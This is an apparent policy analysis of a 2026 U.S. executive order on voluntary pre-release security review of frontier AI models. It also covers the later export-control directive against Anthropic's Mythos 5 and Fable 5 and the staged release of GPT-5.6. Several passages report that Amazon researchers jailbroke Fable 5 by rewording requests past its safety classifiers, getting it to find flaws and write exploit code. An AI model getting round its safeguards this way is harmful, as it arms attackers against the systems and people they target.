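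Companies don't have to take part. *Just Security* argues that a voluntary scheme fails at the main purpose of a safety rule, which is to constrain developers who don't want to be constrained. A reckless company or one controlled by a foreign adversary can stay out, and a cooperative one can stop taking part. Taking part also puts a company at a disadvantage, because a company that waits for the government releases its model later than a competitor that doesn't.

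Matthew Ferren, Nguyen's co-author, still expects the leading American companies to join, if only to avoid stricter rules later. That seems right for the five that already had agreements with CAISI. A Chinese developer is much less likely to join, because it would have to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

The order also sets no consequence for a bad result. Suppose that in mid-September officials find that the model in the example can break into a well-defended bank. They can inform the developer, ask for a delay, or propose that banks get the model first, but the developer may still release it to its partners on October 1. Officials knew about this gap in advance. The day before the planned signing in May, sources told the Daily Signal that the order would put off deciding what to do when a review went badly (Mitchell 2026, *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely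 Punt on Security Concerns*).

De Mooy would fill the gap with a fixed list of outcomes, ranging from release to restriction under a named law. Officials would give written reasons, and the developer could appeal. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. Bearman asks only that the framework set out how companies should act on the findings before they pass a model on.

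The executive order provides no new money for the review. Agencies must carry out the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the Treasury, the NSA and CISA have to find staff and computers within their existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the tests would need and which organisations should do the technical work.

Finally, the review covers only hacking. Bearman would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the ability to speed up AI research without human help. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements, which the order did not cancel, deal with national security risks in general. They are now the main federal check on the dangers the review leaves out, but CAISI has been losing leaders and independence.

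Joe O'Brien of IAPS points to another omission, which concerns models that AI companies use internally. Companies use their best models this way, sometimes long before release, and may never release some of them. The NSA could test such a model, because the order refers to models "under development". But the 30-day access period is counted back from a planned release to partners, so it has no start date if no such release is planned.

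### The case for a light design

Supporters of the order see several of these omissions as strengths. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which generally favours markets over regulation, praised Trump for treating AI as a security problem "without pretending every model should need a federal permission slip". His *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (ICLE, 2026) argues that security depends on getting useful tools to many companies and users quickly. Requiring a licence would slow defenders along with everyone else, and large companies could afford one more easily than small ones.

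Stout also doubts that each new model adds enough danger to justify its own review, because models seem to get better at finding flaws gradually. But Mythos Preview did far better than its predecessor in the Firefox test, which suggests that progress can be sudden, at least for exploits. One test of one model doesn't prove that such jumps are common, but a government would want to hear about one before the partners did.

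The focus on hacking also has a practical defence. *Just Security*, which wanted the review to be mandatory, considers cybersecurity the best place to start because a tester can check whether a model found a real flaw and whether its exploit works. A threshold for hacking can therefore rest on firmer evidence than most. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is much harder, since nobody can carry out that experiment in full.

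Nguyen makes the best argument for keeping the process voluntary. Only the developers can see what their newest models do, so the government cannot assess those models without their help. The review's success will depend less on the legal text than on whether both sides really cooperate. A company forced to take part could hand over a model and volunteer nothing else, while a willing one could explain which of its own tests had produced alarming results.

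The law also limited Trump's options, because an executive order cannot create a licensing system unless Congress has passed a law granting that power. De Mooy names the Defense Production Act, which Biden had relied on, as the main way to compel companies now. Trump had revoked Biden's order, so using the same law for a stricter purpose would have been a remarkable reversal.

Frazier and Rozenshtein think the review is worth its drawbacks. They argue that without an agreed process, the government would still seek access to powerful models, but privately and on terms that changed from case to case. Their argument is persuasive, given that officials had spent April influencing access to Mythos Preview through meetings and objections. But it holds only if the process has terms that people can rely on, and the order contains few such terms.

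Stout and BGR both worry that the voluntary review could become compulsory. Stout said that classified tests combined with a final government determination were "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later". Section 3(c) offers some protection, but a president can amend an executive order, and companies may feel unable to refuse the review even if the order stays the same.

Trump could have closed most of these gaps and kept the review voluntary. The order could have defined when the 30 days start, set out public criteria for trusted partners and listed the possible outcomes. Clearer terms would also have made it harder for officials to demand more than the order allows, which is what critics of regulation fear. Trump left these details to the agencies, which completed the framework in August. The White House had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House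 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

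## Why Trump postponed the order on May 21 and signed it on June 2

Trump signed the order twelve days after calling off a ceremony for an almost identical version. His officials had worked on it for weeks and contradicted each other in public about how much control the government wanted.

### The May 4 report and the comparison with drug approval

On May 4, the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting AI models before their release. A working group of technology executives and officials would study how to do it, and a formal government review was one option. Officials had already described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) noted that some officials wanted the government to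 see new models first but have no power to block them. The order Trump signed in June is close to what they wanted.

Meanwhile, Sean Cairncross's office was discussing a different plan, under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of the two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said this work had begun before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A White House official called talk of executive orders "speculation" and said Trump would announce any policy himself.

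The people in charge of AI policy had also changed. David Sacks had left his White House post in March, though he still advised Trump. Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent told associates they intended to take a more active role.

On May 6, Kevin Hassett made the plan sound much stricter. He said in a television interview that an order might ensure that companies released models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Nusca, 2026, *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a new drug only after the company proves that the drug is safe and works. The same rule for AI would amount to licensing, because no developer could release a model until officials were satisfied.

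Wiles responded that night on X, in only the fourth post from her official account. She wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and that American innovators, "not bureaucracy", would lead the way to safe AI. The next day a senior official said that Hassett's remarks had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the White House wanted "partnership" with the companies, according to *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026). It is hard to see what context would have changed Hassett's meaning, so this was probably a polite way of overruling him. In July the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was still denying the idea, saying "There will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*.

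A former federal official told CyberScoop that the confusion arose partly because the administration took office opposing guardrails of any kind and now had no better word than "guardrails" for what it wanted to do.

### May 19 to 21

Officials had a draft of the order by Tuesday, May 19. Cairncross, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the White House staff secretary Will Scharf briefed Sacks on it early that week. Sacks told them he could accept it, but he wanted companies to have to share their models for a shorter time. This account comes from *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of the *Washington Post*'s report on the affair. *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*, by Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026), reports that the White House began giving details to people in the industry on Tuesday night.

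On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office for a signing the following afternoon. That night Sacks began raising objections, including that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. Officials argued late into the night about how much the order would burden the industry.

On Thursday morning Sacks phoned Trump. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks did it "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it" (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on planes to Washington. Guests received an email saying that details of a new date would follow.

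Trump announced the postponement to reporters at an Oval Office event about refrigerants. Politico reported that he spoke on Thursday morning, but a CBS News story carried by WDEF, *Trump says he’s postponing AI executive order*, said it was early afternoon. He had spoken by 1:26 p.m., the timestamp on *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026).

Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, but didn't say which. He said it might get in the way of America's lead over China, and praised AI for bringing in jobs. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he added, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

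In an interview the next morning, Politico asked Trump whether any technology executives had expressed concerns. He replied, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself" (Burns, Miller and Haslett, *Trump had ‘many’ concerns about AI draft policy order*). He said he would not approve anything "until it's done properly".

### Who or what changed Trump's mind

Everything else about the cancellation comes from unnamed people, and they disagree.

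The evidence is strongest for Sacks's call. A senior White House official and two other people told Politico about it, and the *Post* and Axios heard from their own sources that Sacks had spoken to Trump before the cancellation. These sources may overlap, and the officials who drafted the order had a motive to blame Sacks, an outsider who had gone around them. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment. But the account is consistent with Trump's admission that he had been "hearing concerns" and with what Sacks had been arguing in public that month.

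The evidence that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg persuaded Trump to postpone the order is weaker. Semafor reported that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call it off, and Axios reported that all three spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The *Post* wrote that calls with industry leaders had helped persuade him, but one of its sources said the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg took place on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone.

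Both men's accounts agree with that source. Musk wrote on X that the story was false, that he still didn't know what was in the order, and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Meta said Zuckerberg had also talked to Trump only afterwards. Both men had an obvious interest in denying the story, but a source with no such interest gave the same sequence of events.

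If that sequence is right, neither man caused the cancellation, but they may have prolonged the delay. The same source said Trump told his staff after the calls that the order could not move forward.

Four people told Politico that Trump postponed the signing because several chief executives could not come at such short notice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were expected to send more junior people. Some of Nextgov's sources said the same. A poor turnout may have made it easier for Trump to cancel the event, but it had nothing to do with the text he complained about, and he signed the order in June without guests.

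Trump may also have needed little persuading. One of Axios's sources said Trump "just hates regulation" and called the order "just something doomers wanted", using slang for people who expect AI to end in disaster. Trump's own remarks support this more directly than they support any account of a phone call. But his staff probably would not have invited the heads of five companies if they had known he objected. Most likely, Sacks called about a text that Trump was already inclined to dislike and may not have read closely.

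### Who wanted the order

Inside the administration, Wiles, Bessent, Cairncross and Kratsios had all worked on the order (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026). At a public forum in April, Bessent had called Mythos Preview "very powerful" and said that some banks were better at cybersecurity than others (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). He also wanted the order because he hoped to discuss a similar framework with China, and those talks were on hold until the administration settled its own policy.

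Semafor's sources said the opposition came from officials at the National Economic Council and in Vice President JD Vance's office. The council itself was divided. Its director, Hassett, had compared AI models to drugs, while his deputy, Ryan Baasch, pushed for wording that ruled out compulsory licences. Vance took no clear side in public, saying at a briefing on May 19 that Trump wanted both to win the AI race and to protect people.

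Other officials thought a voluntary order was too weak. Some wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, and some wanted mandatory vetting of every new model, according to *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

Agencies also competed to run the tests. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves. One of Politico's sources said some in the industry sided with the intelligence agencies. Another industry source, speaking to Axios, questioned the Treasury's large role.

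Much of Trump's political base also wanted stricter rules. Days before the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters urged him in an open letter to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. This was roughly what Hassett had described and Wiles had disowned. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

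The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security, a power the draft did not give it. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its figures deserve some caution, but Kahn notes that other polls have also found most Republicans fearful about AI's effects. Trump therefore had to choose between many of his voters and some of his richest supporters. The *Post* counted Musk, Sacks and the major AI companies among the donors who could be central to the party's future fundraising.

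The AI companies did not act as a bloc. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary system. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also told reporters the week before the planned signing that the company had called for some version of the government's tests to become a national requirement. Musk's xAI had agreed to let CAISI test its models only two weeks earlier, so it was hardly opposed to testing itself.

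The industry did push back, mainly over the length of the review. Three people told Politico that industry officials had asked for a limit of 14 days instead of 90. A company could support the order in principle and still lobby hard for a shorter review.

### The arguments for and against signing

Sacks accepted that models like Mythos Preview were dangerous and that the country needed defences. But on his podcast in May he said that government approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. He thought "doomers" were using Mythos to set up a permanent bureaucracy in Washington. He also told Trump that the companies were already cooperating.

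Two weeks earlier, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, had answered a similar point in a statement welcoming the *Times* report, published in Hardin (2026), *White House working group on AI*. He argued that no single company should have the discretion to release a model that undermines national security, and he wanted a review "with real teeth". Anthropic's caution protected the public only because Anthropic happened to be first. This argument answers Sacks well but is a poor case for the order Trump had in front of him, since a reckless company could have ignored a voluntary review.

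Sacks's main warning was that the review would turn into a licence, with companies feeling they needed the government's approval even if no law required it. The drafters had tried to prevent this with the clause against licensing, which Cai (2026) quoted in *Trump's unsigned AI executive order* the day after the cancellation.

The clause addresses a legal worry, but Sacks's worry was practical. A company that sells to the government might not dare to refuse a review, especially if the officials who wanted to tie review to contracts later got their way. Hassett had also given people reason to doubt the word "voluntary" when he spoke of proving models safe. Sacks was right that a disclaimer could not prevent this pressure or doubt.

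Cancelling the order would not stop officials from pressuring companies, because they were already doing so without one. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein, called the existing arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless".

Kahn gives an example of uneven treatment. The White House had objected when Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview to more organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, yet the government did not scrutinise OpenAI's plans to widen access as closely. A company in Anthropic's position would have been better off with a written procedure, even a vague one, because it could at least have asked officials to treat its competitors the same way.

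Sacks also argued that reviews would slow companies down, even for small updates to existing models. The drafters replied that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait. Companies also test their own models before release, so part of the government's review could run at the same time without delaying the release. Still, no one had yet set the threshold, so a developer could not know whether officials would consider its next update minor. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy for a Senate committee under Democratic leadership, thought testing was a "reasonable idea" but saw a "real risk" to the speed of development.

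Sacks said delays could cause the United States to lose the AI race to China. Some officials replied that without a review, China could use the new American models to attack American targets.

Jack Clark expected downloadable Chinese models to be a year to a year and a half behind. A 90-day delay would use up between a sixth and a quarter of that lead, and a 30-day delay at most a twelfth. Even these fractions overstate the loss, because a review delays a model's release but not the developer's work on its successor. The developer would still lose sales and the lessons that come from having many users, both of which matter. The officials' reply is also incomplete, because testing a model for 30 or 90 days helps against Chinese hackers only if somebody uses the time to fix the flaws it finds.

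Sacks's last argument was that a less friendly administration after Trump's could abuse the review, and he pointed to Biden's rules as a warning. Officials answered that the order would not bind future presidents. That slightly misses the point, since Sacks feared that a future president would want to keep the review and expand it. A successor would inherit secret tests, a staff trained to run them and companies used to handing over their models. But Biden had imposed his reporting rules in 2023 without any of these, and a successor who wanted to compel companies would still need a law that allowed it. The order might save a stricter president several months of work, which is a fairly small reason not to sign it.

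Frazier and Rozenshtein also warned that if somebody released a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws on a large scale, a White House with no procedure would improvise under pressure and overreach with "indiscriminate and panicked" rules. They argued for adopting considered rules now. Their warning is plausible, but the draft would have helped less than they implied, because it did not set out what officials should do about a dangerous model, and they would still have had to improvise that part. The order's main advantage in a crisis would be that the right people had already seen the model and knew whom to call.

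### From the cancellation to the signing

A federal official told the *Post* after the cancellation that the order had not been abandoned. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that their models were only becoming more powerful, so the White House could not put off a decision forever. It also reports that aides told some companies they expected Trump to sign something eventually but did not know when.

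Officials worked through the last weekend of May. On Monday, June 1, Wiles and Bessent attended a meeting at the White House. Sacks joined by telephone, so this time he was part of the discussion from the start and could not surprise anyone. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day limit, and approved the order that night. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed the order that day.

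Nobody said publicly why there was no ceremony, but the short timetable probably explains it. Some industry sources told Axios that negotiations were still going on that Tuesday morning, and the Associated Press had reported the signing by early afternoon. In May, a day's notice had been too short for several chief executives, and this time there was even less. A quiet signing also gave opponents no time for another round of calls and meant Trump did not have to publicly celebrate a text he had rejected twelve days earlier. These advantages may have been deliberate, but no source said so.

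People close to the talks disagreed about who had won. WIRED called the signing a victory for Wiles, who had worked with Bessent and Cairncross to revive the order. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day limit, a voluntary framework and an agreement to cover only advanced models (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The article also credits Sacks and Baasch with pushing for the clause against licensing.

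The May draft weakens Sacks's claim because it already contained all of this except the 30-day limit. Sacks may have won some of these points in earlier negotiations, but not by stopping the signing. The shorter review was the only important concession that came out of the delay, and the industry had asked for 14 days rather than 30.

The revision therefore addressed the complaint about delay, and the complaint about China insofar as it rested on delay. Trump did not address Sacks's other objections. The revised order did not strengthen the clause against licensing or explicitly exempt minor updates, and it had no expiry date to keep a later president from inheriting it. The Treasury also kept its leading role.

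Trump accepted in June nearly everything he had turned down in May, so the new wording alone cannot explain why he changed his mind. Two officials told WIRED that his aides had persuaded him he could not wait indefinitely, and large companies were telling the White House the same thing. The officials probably favoured the order and had reason to present the outcome as a success for their side, but their account explains why such a small change was enough. Sacks's presence at the June 1 meeting also made it harder for him to object again afterwards.

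On the day of the signing, the White House tried to settle the question Hassett had raised. It wrote on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because doing so would harm free speech and innovation. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need to rebuild what it had hastily torn down.

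Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the order was imperfect but a step in the right direction. He feared that the government could "weaponize" the NSA Director's discretion against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

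## Export controls and staged releases after the order

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Trump had signed his order, which ruled out compulsory licences, only ten days earlier. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of customers at the government's request.

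### What counts as an export

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners. They mostly cover items with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use" items), such as advanced computer chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether an exporter needs a licence usually depends on the item, the destination and the customer.

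The export rules also cover some exchanges of knowledge that take place entirely inside the United States, because people can later take that knowledge to another country. If a factory in Ohio teaches a Chinese engineer on its staff how to make a controlled machine part, BIS treats the lesson as an export to China, called a "deemed export", and the factory may need a licence for it.

AI models fit this system awkwardly. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the models typically stay on American servers while people abroad use them over the internet. If using a model counts as receiving controlled technology, Anthropic exports that technology every time a foreign national sends the model a request, even from inside the company's San Francisco office.

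Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company. The government does not publish these letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issues a public rule.

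### The June 12 directive

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for dangerous hacking help. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, to leave a margin for error.

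Before Fable 5's release, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had then approved the release. If that is right, officials changed their minds within three days.

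They did so after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had "jailbroken" Fable 5 by wording their requests to get past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House.

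Accounts of what happened next conflict. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* relays that account and adds that Amodei told senior officials in several calls that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. Anthropic's published timeline omits the calls, so it does not settle how much warning the company had.

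Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. He required Anthropic to apply for a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement had no end date and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

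Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the requirement took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Checking the people who logged in to Claude would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that many businesses had built the models into their own software, which foreign employees might use without logging in to Claude. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

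### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

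The law firm found little precedent for using either in this way. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Remote access is the hardest point for the government. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which implies that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

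On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a dozen questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law on emerging technologies requires, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to end the restriction.

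Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that the directive had no interagency review and that Kessler said it needed none, because an is-informed letter does not go through the same process as a licence. That may be a good answer for the power over military intelligence risks, but the representatives had asked about the other power.

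An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, leaving little for the court to block.

### Whether the danger justified it

Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers could have got everything they got from Fable 5 elsewhere. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

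Security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the restrictions, complaining that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Many had a stake in the outcome because their own companies wanted the models. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that defenders had only a short time to prepare before attackers learned to use such models fully, and that the shutdown shortened it.

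A jailbreak of Fable 5 also doesn't explain why Lutnick blocked Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) offers a better explanation. Officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. An export control makes sense as a response to that concern, but the usual letter would have named the customer that worried officials and restricted no one else.

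The breadth of the ban angered allies, some of whom were already using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, found the decision "baffling" because the same administration had been loosening controls on sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick had made Anthropic cut off allied governments a week after Trump issued a national security memorandum meant to stop any company from doing much the same to American forces.

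### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff talked with officials nearly every day and met them at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and government agencies. He named them in an annex and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For the next four days, Lutnick's list determined which organisations could freely use the model. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

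Lutnick removed the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Some Glasswing members waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other American and foreign partners.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, lend staff and computing power for testing, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. Some of this extended its existing work with CAISI. Neither side published the conditions for lifting the controls, so it is unclear which of these promises Lutnick had demanded. He announced on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise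 AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Lutnick acted against Anthropic. The offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

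The same source said officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. In OpenAI's tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome, Sol found flaws and the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete one on its own.

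OpenAI's preview began on June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. OpenAI wrote that it was limiting access at the government's request. It said this "short-term step" should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

OpenAI and reporters described the government's role in the customer list differently. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company sent officials names and they gave feedback. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each by name. These accounts could all be true, since feedback amounts to approval if OpenAI will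 not add a customer over an official's objection. No one has reported that officials rejected a name, or on what grounds they might have.

CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official disputed the term, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." A week earlier, Lutnick had publicly used the word "approve" for Fable 5.

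OpenAI released the model widely on July 9, after a 13-day preview. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, whose technical abilities he called "impressive". This is the best evidence that the delay did some good, but Altman did not list the changes, and he had reason to flatter officials who would be looking at his next model.

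### CNBC's report on access lists

On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One of the two said companies would in future need explicit government approval for their partners in a limited release, according to ChinaTechNews, which reposted the article. The White House responded as it had over GPT-5.6.

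The record for June supports CNBC's sources. Lutnick's annex was a government list of permitted users, and OpenAI admitted that it had limited access at the government's request. The sources' prediction about future releases is harder to believe, because it rests on one person's word and the White House denied it.

### Whether this was licensing

A licensing system has a rule on who needs permission, a way to apply for it, a decision by an official, and a penalty for going ahead without it. The government's treatment of the two companies included only some of these.

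| Part of a licence | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A private letter to one company, with no published criteria | None |
| Application | Required by the letter, though no report shows that Anthropic filed one | OpenAI gave officials customers' names and let CAISI test the model |
| Decision | Lutnick lifted the requirement in two steps | A "green light", according to a source who spoke to Axios; the White House denies it |
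| Penalty | Criminal and civil | None stated |

Anthropic faced a licence requirement for 18 days. There was no general rule, so the company could not have known in advance that Fable 5 would need permission, or what would satisfy Lutnick. That made its position worse than it would have been under an ordinary licensing system.

Whether the staged release of GPT-5.6 was voluntary depends on whether OpenAI could have refused it. Nobody is known to have threatened the company, and it gave its own reason for the staged release, saying that tests could not capture every way people might misuse the model. But when Altman spoke with Lutnick, he knew what Lutnick had done to Anthropic less than two weeks earlier. When a congressman later asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination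 of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. A process is not really voluntary if the official in charge of export controls presents them as the alternative. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how OpenAI released GPT-5.6, even though no law required the company to ask permission.

Critics on the right and the left made similar objections. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute predicted that companies would compete for political favours instead of customers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the directive "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", though he also blamed Anthropic for inviting controls on frontier models. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, David Sacks repeated his warning about losing to China.

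On the left, the Center for American Progress feared favouritism, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration was making policy through private letters to individual companies when it could make rules for everyone. Ball, who had worked for Trump, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power".

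Sriram Krishnan replied for the administration that there would be no "FDA for AI". In one sense this is correct, because officials are known to have held back only a few models that they considered unusually dangerous. Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, and Axios mentioned no restriction on either. But OpenAI, unlike a drug company, did not know beforehand what evidence it had to supply and could not challenge a refusal.

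The case for intervening rests on the models' reported hacking abilities. Despite its doubts about the law, Mayer Brown thought these abilities gave the government a factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use them. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and a Commerce spokesman pointed out that the department had resolved its concerns with Anthropic in only two weeks.

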